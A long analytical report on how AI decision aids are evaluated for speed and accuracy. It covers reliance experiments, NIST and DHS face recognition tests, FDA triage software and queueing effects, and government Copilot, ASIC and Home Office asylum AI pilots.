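Results from volunteers give a reasonable idea of what can go wrong, but are a poor guide to how often it will happen in a particular office. Even studies of professionals differ from real work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because of a pile of cases, not a 10-second countdown.

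### What a tester has to record

The table shows what the researchers measured and published. Most of them set a time limit and did not report how long people took, so their results are better evidence of how haste affects accuracy than of how long a proper check takes.

| Study | Speed | Accuracy | Error severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Viewing time set at 2, 5 or 10 seconds | 65% alone, 79% with advice | None |
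| Swaroop and colleagues | 41 to 79 seconds a puzzle with advice | Score of 74% to 79% with advice | Half marks for second-best answers |
| Everett and colleagues | 631 or 688 seconds a case | 85% or 82% with advice | Separate score for diagnosis and next steps |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10-second limit or none | Off by about 12 points with advice | Size of error after harmful changes |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Limit of 7 or 10 seconds | Mainly switching | None |
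| Kahn and colleagues | Limit of 7 or 10 seconds | Wrong advice followed 8% or 18% of the time | None |
| Baker and colleagues | Limit of 2.5 seconds | 50% to 90%, depending on the advice | None |

A tester needs separate counts of how people respond to right and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) offers a ready-made scheme. It records whether people followed or overrode the AI when it was correct and when it was incorrect, and how many seconds they spent on each page.

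The tester should also know what each person would have decided alone. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use this information. Relative AI reliance measures how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the aid was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often people kept the right answer when they were right at first and the aid was wrong. These measures would have avoided the problem with the cadets' figures.

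Asking people for an answer before they see the advice slows them down and can make them rely on the aid less. If real users will see the advice immediately, the test would make them look more careful than they are. Testers could instead have a separate group decide the same cases without the aid, or collect unaided answers weeks earlier, as Rosbach and colleagues did.

Testers who plant known errors in AI advice need enough of them to estimate how often officials accept bad advice. If officials accepted 10 of 20 planted errors, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 27 to 73 percent. If they accepted 50 of 100, the range would narrow to about 40 to 60 percent. But if testers plant too many, officials who keep finding errors may become warier than they would be in normal work.

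Tests also need to report checking time separately for right and wrong advice. If officials spend 20 seconds on every recommendation, right or wrong, and accept most of the planted errors, they are probably saving time by not checking. If they spend much longer on the wrong recommendations and catch them, the average time will depend on how often the aid errs, so a test with fewer errors than the aid makes in real use will make it look faster than it is.

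Confidence helps to show which errors will go unnoticed. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, pathologists who had been guessing switched to a wrong verdict 33 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for those who had been sure of their answer. The pathologists felt more confident with the AI's help, and those who felt more confident also relied on it more. Testers should therefore ask people how confident they are both before and after they see the advice. Officials who become more confident after wrong advice are unlikely to ask a colleague to check their decision.

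These measures suit aids that give one answer at a time. But an assistant may contribute to dozens of small choices in a document or a program, with no single recommendation to accept or reject. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of reliance for such work and tests it on people building web applications with AI tools, 20 of whom had one hour and 20 of whom had four. A person can sensibly hand over a lot of work to a good assistant, though, so a tester would still have to find the faults in the finished product and work out which ones the person should have caught.

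## Civil tests that report speed and accuracy together

Many civil aids have a much narrower job than helping to write a document. They match a face to a database, for example, or pick out the scans a doctor should read first. Testers can mark each output right or wrong, and a computer can time it, so several US agencies score the same system on both speed and accuracy.

### Face recognition at NIST

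The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition software. Developers submit their algorithms and NIST runs them on its own images, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018). Under later rules (NIST 2021), a developer may submit only one algorithm every four months, which limits how much developers can learn about the hidden images by trial and error.

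In the identification test, the software searches a gallery of known faces for the person in a new photograph. It makes a miss if it fails to find someone who is in the gallery, and a false alarm if it reports a match for someone who is not in the gallery. Developers can trade one error for the other by changing the threshold, which is how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. NIST therefore compares algorithms' miss rates at the same false alarm rate.

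One of the best algorithms in 2024, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.15 percent of people at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). At those rates, it would miss 15 people in 10,000 searches for people in the gallery and raise 10 false alarms in 10,000 searches for people who were not in it.

Precision can still be low when very few of the people checked are in the gallery. If an airport checked 100,000 travellers a day and 10 of them were on a watch list, NEC's software would usually find all 10 but also raise about 100 false alarms. About 1 alert in 11 would be correct.

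The algorithms have kept improving. In August 2026, the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top performance in NIST's latest results. According to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), the company came first in every test on police mugshots, including one with a gallery of 12 million people, and cut its errors on visa photographs by more than 40 percent from its 2025 entry. A 40 percent cut could mean a fall from 5 percent to 3 percent or from 0.05 percent to 0.03 percent, so a buyer also needs the error rates themselves.

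NIST also records how long the software takes, and caps the time for some operations. The software first turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face, and then compares templates. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) notes that one version of NEC's software prepared templates much faster than another but missed twenty times as many people. Someone who saw only the timings would probably choose the less accurate version.

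### Timing people as well as computers

NIST's timings exclude the time a traveller takes to find the camera and look at it. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes this time in its Biometric Technology Rallies, which test complete systems on volunteers at a site in Maryland.

In the first rally, in 2018, 364 volunteers made 4,368 assessments over ten days, according to Biometric Update's *DHS very pleased with biometric technology rally*. DHS wanted each system to take an average of five seconds to use. It also wanted each system to identify 99 percent of volunteers in under 20 seconds, HSToday reported. The second goal combines speed and accuracy, because a correct identification that takes 25 seconds does not count towards the 99 percent. DHS also counted failures to take a usable picture, which a test on stored photographs can easily leave out.

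Slides from DHS S&T, the department's science and technology directorate, put the results on one scorecard, with each system's time in seconds alongside its other scores. Symbols show whether each system reached a minimum threshold and a more demanding goal. This layout would let a reader quickly spot a system that was fast but unreliable.

In 2019, 7 of 14 systems met the goal of less than five seconds per transaction, according to Defense Daily. Five met the goal of satisfying more than 95 percent of volunteers. Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Biometric Technology Rally results suggest face best for fast processing* reported that four matching algorithms identified everyone when paired with one of the capture systems, but that score does not count false alarms.

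The 2022 rally tested systems on small groups of people in a crowded setting. ExecutiveGov (2023) reports that 575 volunteers tried four camera systems, and DHS ran the pictures through ten algorithms. The cameras caused most of the failures. NIST's test could not have shown this, because it gives every algorithm the same finished pictures.

DHS later reported, in January 2025, that fully operational systems, such as identity checks at airports, worked more than 99 percent of the time on average, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. A failure rate just under 1 percent would still affect almost 1,000 of every 100,000 travellers.

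### NIST's 2026 platform for testing AI models

In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models that take both images and text. Participation is voluntary. As in its face recognition tests, NIST withholds the test data so that developers cannot train on it.

The platform opened with three tests and the scores of one example model. In one test, the model answers questions about images of quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons. In another, it judges whether software has correctly identified variations in a person's DNA. In the third, it decides whether three frames from a video show a public safety event. The scores in the table come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, and lower is better. The last column gives the score for answering without using the image.

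| Test | Trials | Measure | Example model | Ignoring the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 | 0.22 or less, by giving three equal probabilities |
| DNA variations | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.56 | 0.50, by guessing |
| Public safety | 3,000 | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms | 0.07 | 1.00, by always answering "no" |

The example model did worse than an uninformed answer on two of the three tests. This result is weak evidence of what other models can do, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

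None of the tests scores speed. This is odd for the public safety test, which NIST (2026) introduces by pointing out that a slow response to an emergency can lead to deaths. A model that took ten minutes to answer would get the same score as one that gave the same answers in a second.

The public safety test does weight errors, using a version of the expected-cost formula without the cost of time. As written, it counts a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a miss. NIST may have swapped the two numbers, since missing an emergency is usually worse than making a dispatcher look at a picture. The specification also assumes that only 1 percent of cases are real events. The score is therefore:

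*Score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate*

With 3,000 trials, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score. The example model scored 0.07, so either it raised no false alarms or NIST used other weights. If a miss were weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, the multiplier would be about 5 instead of 1,980. The best model under one set of weights could easily be among the worst under the other. NIST deserves credit for publishing the formula, because outsiders can check it.

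### What the FDA asks of triage software

Triage software checks medical scans for signs of an urgent condition, such as a stroke, and moves suspicious scans up the queue or alerts a specialist. A doctor still reads every scan. The FDA has cleared more than 87 of these products.

The FDA's rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires companies to show that their software provides "effective triage", such as a shorter time to review. The product's labelling must include both the triage results and the software's accuracy, along with the statistical uncertainty. Hospitals therefore receive both, although the rule sets no minimum for either.

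Companies usually report accuracy as sensitivity (recall) and specificity, the share of scans without the condition that the software does not flag. For one category of triage software, the FDA accepts high accuracy as evidence of effective triage. It looks for an "area under the curve" above 95 percent, which means the software would rate a random scan with the condition as more suspicious than a random scan without it more than 95 percent of the time.

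A company may also set its own targets. For software that looks for bleeding in the brain, Innolitics lists goals of at least 80 percent for both sensitivity and specificity. The software achieved 93 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. It sent an alert in about half a minute, compared with 38 minutes under ordinary care, but the company had set no explicit target for time.

Average times can look better than they should when they leave out cases the software missed. The first product of this kind, which the FDA authorised in 2018, looks for blocked arteries in the brain. It had a sensitivity of 87.8 percent and cut the average time to notify a specialist from 58.7 minutes to 7.3, according to Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc*. But the timing covered only 44 scans, all of which the software had flagged correctly. If the scans it missed took the usual 58.7 minutes, the average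 for all patients with a blockage would be about 13.6 minutes, which is still a large saving but almost twice the published figure.

For some products, the only reported time is the software's own response time. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* lists a response time of 13.1 seconds for an aid that checks X-rays for collapsed lungs. How much sooner a doctor sees the X-ray depends on the queue.

### How a missed scan ends up waiting longer

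In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how much time triage software saves.

In an invented example, five scans an hour arrive at random and one radiologist reads an average of six an hour. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most scans take less than the average of ten minutes but a few take much longer. The radiologist is busy five sixths of the time. Scans still have to wait, because several may arrive close together or one may take a long time to read:

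*Mean wait = (5/6 × 10) ÷ (1 − 5/6) = 50 minutes*

The hospital then installs software that flags 20 percent of scans. The radiologist finishes the scan in hand before taking the next flagged one. Flagged scans take up one sixth of the radiologist's time, and they wait only for the scan in hand and for other flagged scans. The rest also have to wait for flagged scans that arrive after them. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give general formulas for this arrangement, which here become:

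*Mean wait if flagged = (5/6 × 10) ÷ (1 − 1/6) = 10 minutes*

*Mean wait if not flagged = (5/6 × 10) ÷ [(1 − 1/6) × (1 − 5/6)] = 60 minutes*

The average wait over all scans is still 50 minutes, because the software reorders the queue but does not help the radiologist read faster. A hospital that measured only the average wait would conclude that the software had no effect.

An urgent scan that the software misses waits 60 minutes, 10 minutes longer than before the hospital installed it. The average wait for urgent scans therefore depends on sensitivity:

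*Mean wait if urgent = (sensitivity × 10) + ((1 − sensitivity) × 60)*

At a sensitivity of 90 percent, urgent scans wait an average of 15 minutes, 35 minutes less than without the software. But one urgent patient in ten is worse off. If sensitivity were 20 percent, urgent scans would wait an average of 50 minutes, the same as without the software, because flagging one scan in five at random would also catch 20 percent of the urgent ones.

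The results also depend on what the radiologist does when an alert arrives. Thompson and colleagues assumed that the radiologist would stop other work and read the flagged scan immediately. Under that assumption, flagged scans in the example would wait 2 minutes and the others would wait 62 minutes.

The time saved depends even more on how busy the hospital is. If three scans an hour arrived instead of five, the mean wait without the software would be 10 minutes. With it, flagged scans would wait about 6 minutes and the rest about 11. At the same accuracy, the software would shorten the wait for flagged patients by about 4 minutes instead of 40.

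Patients with a different urgent condition can also end up waiting longer. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a busy clinic whose software checked for blocked arteries in the brain but not for bleeding around it. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with blockages, those with bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer than before. When the researchers made the software flag scans more readily, the extra wait grew to about 50 minutes because more false alarms were placed ahead of these patients in the queue. A test that timed only patients with the target condition would not measure this delay.

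### What happened in a real hospital

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, checked the model against records from a university hospital. They looked at 11,252 chest scans from before and after the hospital installed software that searches for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report for every patient with a clot, including those whose clots the software missed.

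| | Before | After | Saving | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 29.6 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The time saved outside working hours was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The model fits both results reasonably well, which supports the idea that the software helps mainly when there is a queue. That idea may explain why earlier studies disagreed. One that Thompson and colleagues cite found no significant time saving for suspected clots. Another found that the median wait for clots discovered by accident on other scans fell from more than five days to about two and a half hours.

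The hospital evidence has weaknesses. The researchers compared different periods instead of assigning scans at random, so other changes at the hospital could have affected the times. They also excluded 5,327 scans, almost a third of the original total, because the records showed the report finishing before the scan did. Staff had entered the scan times by hand, so some of the remaining times are probably wrong too, by amounts too small to notice.

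In the model, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would reduce the software's saving to almost nothing. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software should therefore compare it with hiring another radiologist, who would cost more but would also shorten the wait for patients whose clots the software misses.

### Why these tests keep both measures

The table shows what each test measured and published.

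| Test | Speed | Accuracy | Error severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition | Computing time | Misses at a fixed false alarm rate | None |
| DHS rallies | Seconds per transaction | Share of volunteers identified | None |
| NIST's 2026 platform | None | Errors, with confidence intervals | One test weights misses against false alarms |
| FDA triage reviews | Often time to notification | Sensitivity and specificity | Accuracy for some subgroups, such as disease stages |
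| University hospital study | Time to first report | Taken from the manufacturer's test | None |

These tests report speed and accuracy together partly because their tasks have a fairly firm ground truth. NIST knows who is in each photograph, and DHS knows which volunteer is in front of the camera. The ground truth for medical scans is less certain because it usually comes from experts, but still much firmer than a judgement that a military plan is viable.

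The tasks are also easy to repeat. NIST can run a new algorithm on the same images and record its errors and computing time together, so measuring both takes little more work than measuring one. Asylum assessments are harder to repeat because an official will remember a claim they have already assessed.

The law gives companies a reason to produce both figures for triage software, because they must show effective triage and report accuracy to sell it. This pressure could weaken if the FDA agrees to a manufacturer's October 2025 request to exempt some radiology AI, including triage software, from part of its premarket review. The proposal, reported by the American College of Radiology, would add other controls in exchange.

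Known answers and repeatable tasks make it easier to report both speed and accuracy, but do not ensure that anyone will. NIST's 2026 platform has known answers and repeatable tasks but omits speed. DHS published both measures because it had set goals for both before the rallies began. The general AI rules in the United States and Europe do not require agencies to do this.

### What the tests leave out

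Almost none of these tests grades errors by how much harm they do. A face recognition algorithm gets the same penalty for a false alarm whether the alarm would delay a traveller by a minute or lead to an arrest. The FDA comes closest, because its rule requires results for groups such as patients at different stages of a disease. A hospital could use these results to see whether the software tends to miss mild cases or dangerous ones.

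The university hospital's records showed where each clot was, from the main arteries of the lungs to their smallest branches, so the study could have compared waiting times by location. Thompson and colleagues reported how common each location was but not how long patients with clots there waited. Clots in the main arteries are generally more dangerous, so a saving of 22 minutes would be worth much more if it went mainly to patients who had them.

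The tests also provide little evidence about how people react to the software. In the queueing model, radiologists read at the same speed with or without it. A radiologist who trusts the software might skim the scans it did not flag, which would shorten the queue but make the radiologist more likely to miss a clot that the software missed. If a test measured only waiting times, this would look like an improvement.

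For strokes, the FDA researchers found a way to convert waiting time into harm. Their 2023 paper cites evidence that for every 15 minutes sooner doctors treat patients, about 4 in 100 end up with less disability. In the queueing example, urgent patients wait 35 minutes less on average, so about 9 in 100 would benefit, provided that treatment also starts 35 minutes sooner. That average includes the patients the software misses, who wait 10 minutes longer. By the same conversion, the extra wait would leave 2 to 3 in 100 of the missed patients with more disability than they would have had without the software.

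## Pilots of AI assistants in government offices

Governments that gave AI assistants to their own staff have mostly asked the staff how much time they saved, because most office work lacks the kind of records that show how long hospital patients waited for a report. There is also no answer key for marking work such as a briefing note. A few organisations did have someone mark the work as well, and their results were more mixed.

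### Twenty-six minutes a day

The largest British trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Twelve public bodies gave it to 20,000 staff from October to December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

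The figure comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered near the end of the trial. They chose a range for the time they saved on an average day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Service took the midpoint of each range and counted the top range as 60 minutes. The trial had no comparison group. The Service also wanted to learn whether assistants improve the quality of work, but it relied on users' opinions for that too.

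Counting the top range as 60 minutes probably makes the average too low. But the lowest possible answer was zero, so people whom Copilot slowed down couldn't report it. In a similar trial across the Australian government, up to 7 percent of participants said Copilot added time to their activities, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*.

The 36 percent of licence holders who answered may also have been the keenest users. If the others saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 licence holders would be about 9 minutes.

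Usage records from the Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, provide a rough check on the survey's figure of 26 minutes saved per day. Licence holders there averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or slightly more than one a day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes. That is plausible for a long report but not for an email. The survey figure probably describes regular users better than the average licence holder.

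### What people can report about their own work

Self-reports can provide information that only the user has, such as whether they threw a draft away or why they stopped using the tool. One Business and Trade official with a hearing disability said Copilot's meeting notes made it possible to relax in meetings, a benefit that timing tasks would not have measured.

Time saved is much harder to report, because people have to compare how long a task took with how long they think it would have taken without the assistant. Those who like the tool may give a longer estimate. Some people also tend to give positive answers whatever they think, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias.

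Users are even less able to report errors, because they can count only the ones they notice. When the Department for Business and Trade asked whether people had ever encountered false or misleading information in Copilot's output, 22 percent said yes and 43 percent said no. Those who said no include both people whose outputs were accurate and people who missed the mistakes.

### Checking the diaries against a clock

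The Department for Business and Trade went further than the cross-government trial. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) lists use, time savings and satisfaction among the evaluation's aims. In November 2024 the department asked its roughly 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 300 returned usable diaries. For each task, they recorded how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot.

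The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) then corrects its estimate of time saved for wasted work. If someone spends half an hour making an image with Copilot and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand, the raw saving is an hour and a half. But if they discard the image, or would never have made one without Copilot, the department counts a loss of half an hour instead.

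This correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours per task. For images, it turned a saving of 1.5 hours into a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents held up best, at 1.3 hours.

The Department for Business and Trade found no time saving on presentations after it subtracted wasted work. The cross-government survey did not subtract wasted work, and its users reported saving 19 minutes on presentations. The department warns against comparing its results with those of other departments because their methods differ. That difference is a likely reason why the same product looked better in the cross-government survey.

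Researchers at the department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and timed them. An analyst who had not been told who used Copilot marked the results out of 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
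| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |

Copilot users were faster at every task except data analysis, but recommending Copilot for slides on that basis could be a mistake. It saved less than 8 minutes, and correcting a slide that scored 1.5 could easily take longer. For summaries, Copilot users were both much faster and more accurate.

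These results are very uncertain, because at most three people did each task with Copilot and at most three without it. One careless person could have produced any of the differences. Some Copilot users also added the department's AI disclaimer to their work, so the marker would have known they had used Copilot unless someone removed it first.

The department concluded that self-report bias had only a small effect on its estimates of time saved. Its results for data analysis tasks are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Diary keepers reported saving more than half an hour per task, while the people researchers observed took about four and a half minutes longer with Copilot and made more mistakes. The department also found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, although it had collected little data on this.

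### Adding people without the assistant

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares survey responses from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and covered head-office staff, not the people who deal with claimants in job centres. After adjusting for differences in grade, job and attitude to AI, the department estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

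The comparison with non-users is better evidence than the 26-minute figure, because the non-users were describing how they really worked. But the licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the adjustment can remove only the differences that the survey measured. The department also took no measurements before the trial, and all its times come from people's memories.

Its evidence on quality is weaker. Users rated their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than non-users rated theirs, and 73 percent said Copilot had improved it. No one else assessed the work, so the ratings would not reflect errors that users didn't notice, such as an important caveat that Copilot had dropped.

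A manager might catch a mistake, but 61 percent of managers in one survey from Australia's Copilot trial could not confidently identify Copilot outputs, so they would not know which documents to check more carefully. Australian staff were also slightly less positive about quality than speed. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity* findings, 69 percent agreed that Copilot made them faster, and 61 percent agreed that it improved their work.

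### Marking human and AI summaries blind

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, hired Amazon's cloud computing business to run a trial from 15 January to 16 February 2024, according to interest.co.nz. A language model summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and ten ASIC staff did the same task. Separate reviewers then scored both sets of summaries without being told that AI was involved.

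Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reports that the human summaries scored 81 percent and the AI ones 47 percent. The gap was much smaller for coherence and consistency. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* gives the AI 10 out of 15 on that measure and the humans 12, but gives the AI only 5 for identifying recommendations about conflicts of interest. A manager who judged the AI summaries by how smoothly they read would have greatly overrated them.

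According to jmason.ie (2024), three of the five reviewers said they had guessed they were reading AI text, so the blinding was imperfect. The reviewers also thought the summaries could create extra work, since staff would have to check them against the originals.

ASIC's trial used Llama2-70B, a model Meta released in 2023. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports that ASIC expected later models to do better. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial's score is a poor guide to current assistants. Its method is still more useful than its score, because it marked human and AI summaries of the same documents in the same way. The trial did not test how well a person would work with the AI's summary.

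### The asylum pilots

The British Home Office tested its two asylum tools on work with far higher stakes. One is the interview summariser described at the start. The other is a search assistant that uses the department's policy notes to answer officials' questions about conditions in a claimant's country.

Officials in both pilots logged their own times, with or without the tool, so nobody had to estimate how long the work would have taken otherwise. This makes the Home Office's figure of 23 minutes more trustworthy than the Copilot figures.

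The comparison group for the summaries was small, with 15 officials in each of two eight-week phases. They logged 95 cases, while officials using the tool logged 334, so a few unusually slow readers could have noticeably shifted the average.

Removing the 9 percent of summaries that were faulty may also have made the tool appear to save more time than it did. If the model did worst on long or confused interviews, removing those cases left easier ones in the group using summaries, while the comparison group still included hard ones. Suppose the removed cases would each have taken two hours without the tool, compared with an average of 72 minutes for all cases. Leaving them out would lower the average by almost 5 minutes even if the tool had no effect, which would explain part of the saving but not most of it.

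Of the 26 officials who answered the Home Office survey about the summaries, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it contained the right amount of information. The department also reports that 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, even though specialists had removed the ones they considered faulty.

The search assistant appeared to save more time. The 50 officials who used it spent 37 minutes less per case on country research than the 30 who did not. The evidence on accuracy came from the users, 79 percent of whom were confident that the tool represented the policy notes correctly. The Home Office had specialists check the summaries but reported no similar check of the search assistant's answers.

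The department reviewed samples of decisions and concluded that neither tool had affected quality, but the samples were probably too small to support this. Even if reviewers had checked every logged case in the summary pilot, it would have had only about an even chance of detecting a drop in the share of decisions upheld from 80 percent in the comparison group to 71 percent in the group using summaries. The reviewers checked only some of the cases, and the department did not publish how many.

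*Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written by lawyers for the campaign group Open Rights Group, examined the pilots and also found no adequate assessment of the effect on decisions.

### What happened after the pilots

The Home Office gave the search assistant to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summariser to all caseworkers from April 2026, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group wants to ban AI from immigration decisions, but its main figures come from the department's answers to MPs and freedom of information requests.

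Those answers contain the only 2026 accuracy figures for either tool. Between April and July, specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them, or 22 percent. They reviewed 56 a second time and failed 30, or 15 percent of the original sample, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true failure rate, counting only failures on second review, is probably between 10 and 20 percent.

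The pilot's rate of faulty summaries was higher, at 9 percent, but the summaries have not necessarily become worse, because the specialists may have marked them differently. At the higher rate, the summaries save time overall only if correcting a faulty one takes less than about 156 minutes on average, down from about 256.

The bigger change is that specialists checked every summary in the pilot but now check only 0.3 percent, by the Open Rights Group's estimate. The figure is approximate because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produces, so the group used the number of cases instead, about 70,000 over the four months. If 150 of every 1,000 summaries are faulty, specialists who check three of the 1,000 will find fewer than one faulty summary on average.

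An inbox where officials can report bad summaries received seven reports in four months, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). People rarely use voluntary reporting channels, so the low count does not show that faults are rare. Officials may overlook faults or correct them without reporting them. A minister confirmed in August that testing of the search assistant had ended.

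### Why omissions are harder to catch

A clumsy sentence in a summary delays an official by a few seconds, and an official who doubts a statement can look it up in the transcript. Page references would make that quicker, but they would not help with omissions. To confirm that a summary has left out nothing important, someone has to read the whole transcript, which takes about as long as working without the tool. An official who skips this check saves time but risks missing a fact.

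A fact left out of an AI summary of an asylum interview could decide the claim. Officials also judge whether an account is consistent, so an omission can do harm even if the fact emerges later. If the summary leaves out a threat that the claimant described at interview, and the claimant's lawyer then mentions it in a letter, an official who relied on the summary might think the claimant invented it after the interview. Claimants would be best placed to spot the omission, but they do not see the summaries, and the Home Office does not tell them that it used AI.

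The department's marking form gives omissions less weight than this suggests. Specialists score each summary on five criteria. Illingworth found that a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail it. A specialist could still judge a summary with a glaring gap not useful, but one with a subtler gap might pass.

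Medical researchers have started to assess harm separately from the number of errors. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) proposes a way to assess both the clinical safety of AI summaries and how often the model makes things up.

### Appeals and other late signs of error

None of these evaluations followed cases to see whether a tribunal later overturned the decision or a colleague had to correct the work. Appeals take too long for an eight-week pilot, and small changes take many cases to detect. If tribunals overturned 10 percent of refusals and faulty summaries raised this to 12 percent, researchers would need about 3,800 refusals with the tool and 3,800 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. The Home Office handles enough cases for such a test and could have introduced the summariser in some offices before others.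 Now that all caseworkers have it, researchers have no obvious comparison group.

Appeals would also miss people who received asylum on weak evidence, since they have no reason to appeal. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team re-examined 47 asylum grants and found that 37 had too little evidence behind them. This finding comes from the borders inspector's report on asylum casework, which the Electronic Immigration Network covered in *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*.

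The inspector found that a strong focus on productivity had contributed to a decline in the quality of decisions. This is evidence of the crowding out that Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted, although it concerns how officials were managed, not how AI was tested. The summariser was not yet in general use, and the inspector did not blame the search assistant.

According to the Open Rights Group's analysis, the average time from interview to decision has been 29 percent longer since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and monthly decisions have fallen by about 42 percent. The AI tools probably did not cause this, since staff turnover and policy changes can have far larger effects.

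The table shows what each organisation measured and published.

| Evaluation | Comparison group | Speed | Accuracy | Error severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government Copilot | None | 26 minutes a day, recalled | Users' opinions | None |
| Business and Trade, diaries | None | Up to 1.3 hours a task, estimated by users | Share of users who noticed false information | None |
| Business and Trade, set tasks | 5 people | Observed | Marked out of 5 | None |
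| Work and Pensions | 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day, recalled | Users' opinions | None |
| ASIC | 10 staff | None | 47% for AI, 81% for people | None |
| Home Office summaries, pilot | 15 officials in each phase | 23 minutes a transcript, self-logged | 9% faulty | None |
| Home Office policy search, pilot | 30 officials | 37 minutes a case, self-logged | Users' opinions | None |
| Home Office summaries, 2026 | None | None | 22% failed first check, 15% failed twice | Scores on five criteria, unpublished |

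### Does a responsible official make the faults harmless?

The Home Office's main defence is that trained caseworkers make every decision and the tools only help them. In April 2026 the minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document (Parallel Parliament). If officials always read all the evidence, they will find whatever an AI summary left out.

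However, the 23 minutes saved came out of the time officials spent reviewing the transcript. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead of the transcript. This claim may be too strong, because some officials in the pilot used the summary to refresh their memory. They could have read the full transcript once and skipped only a second reading. The department could check this by recording how long officials keep each transcript open.

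Experiments on reliance suggest that even trained people accept some wrong advice, and asylum officials' working conditions make such advice harder to catch. The inspector found that asylum units had missed their quality targets for more than two years and that decision-makers who left had typically spent only about 11 months in the job.

A tired official reading a 50-page transcript will miss things too, so AI summaries might still be better than the official's own notes even if 15 percent of them are faulty. The Home Office has not tested this, but it could do so the way ASIC did, by having specialists mark officials' notes and AI summaries of the same interviews without knowing which were which.

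Departments also say that pilots are meant to guide adoption, not to prove that a tool is safe. This is a reasonable justification for small samples. The Home Office acknowledged the limits of its pilots and recommended fixing the known faults before a full rollout, then evaluating the tools again on a larger scale.

But officials and ministers soon treated the early figures as results. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the Copilot trial showed that AI tools were "saving civil servants time every day", according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. Nine of the twelve public bodies kept their licences, and the government expanded to 31,000 licences, according to Microsoft's *AI Data Drop*. In March 2026, when an MP asked about the merits of using AI on asylum claims, Norris cited the pilots' figures of 23 and 37 minutes.

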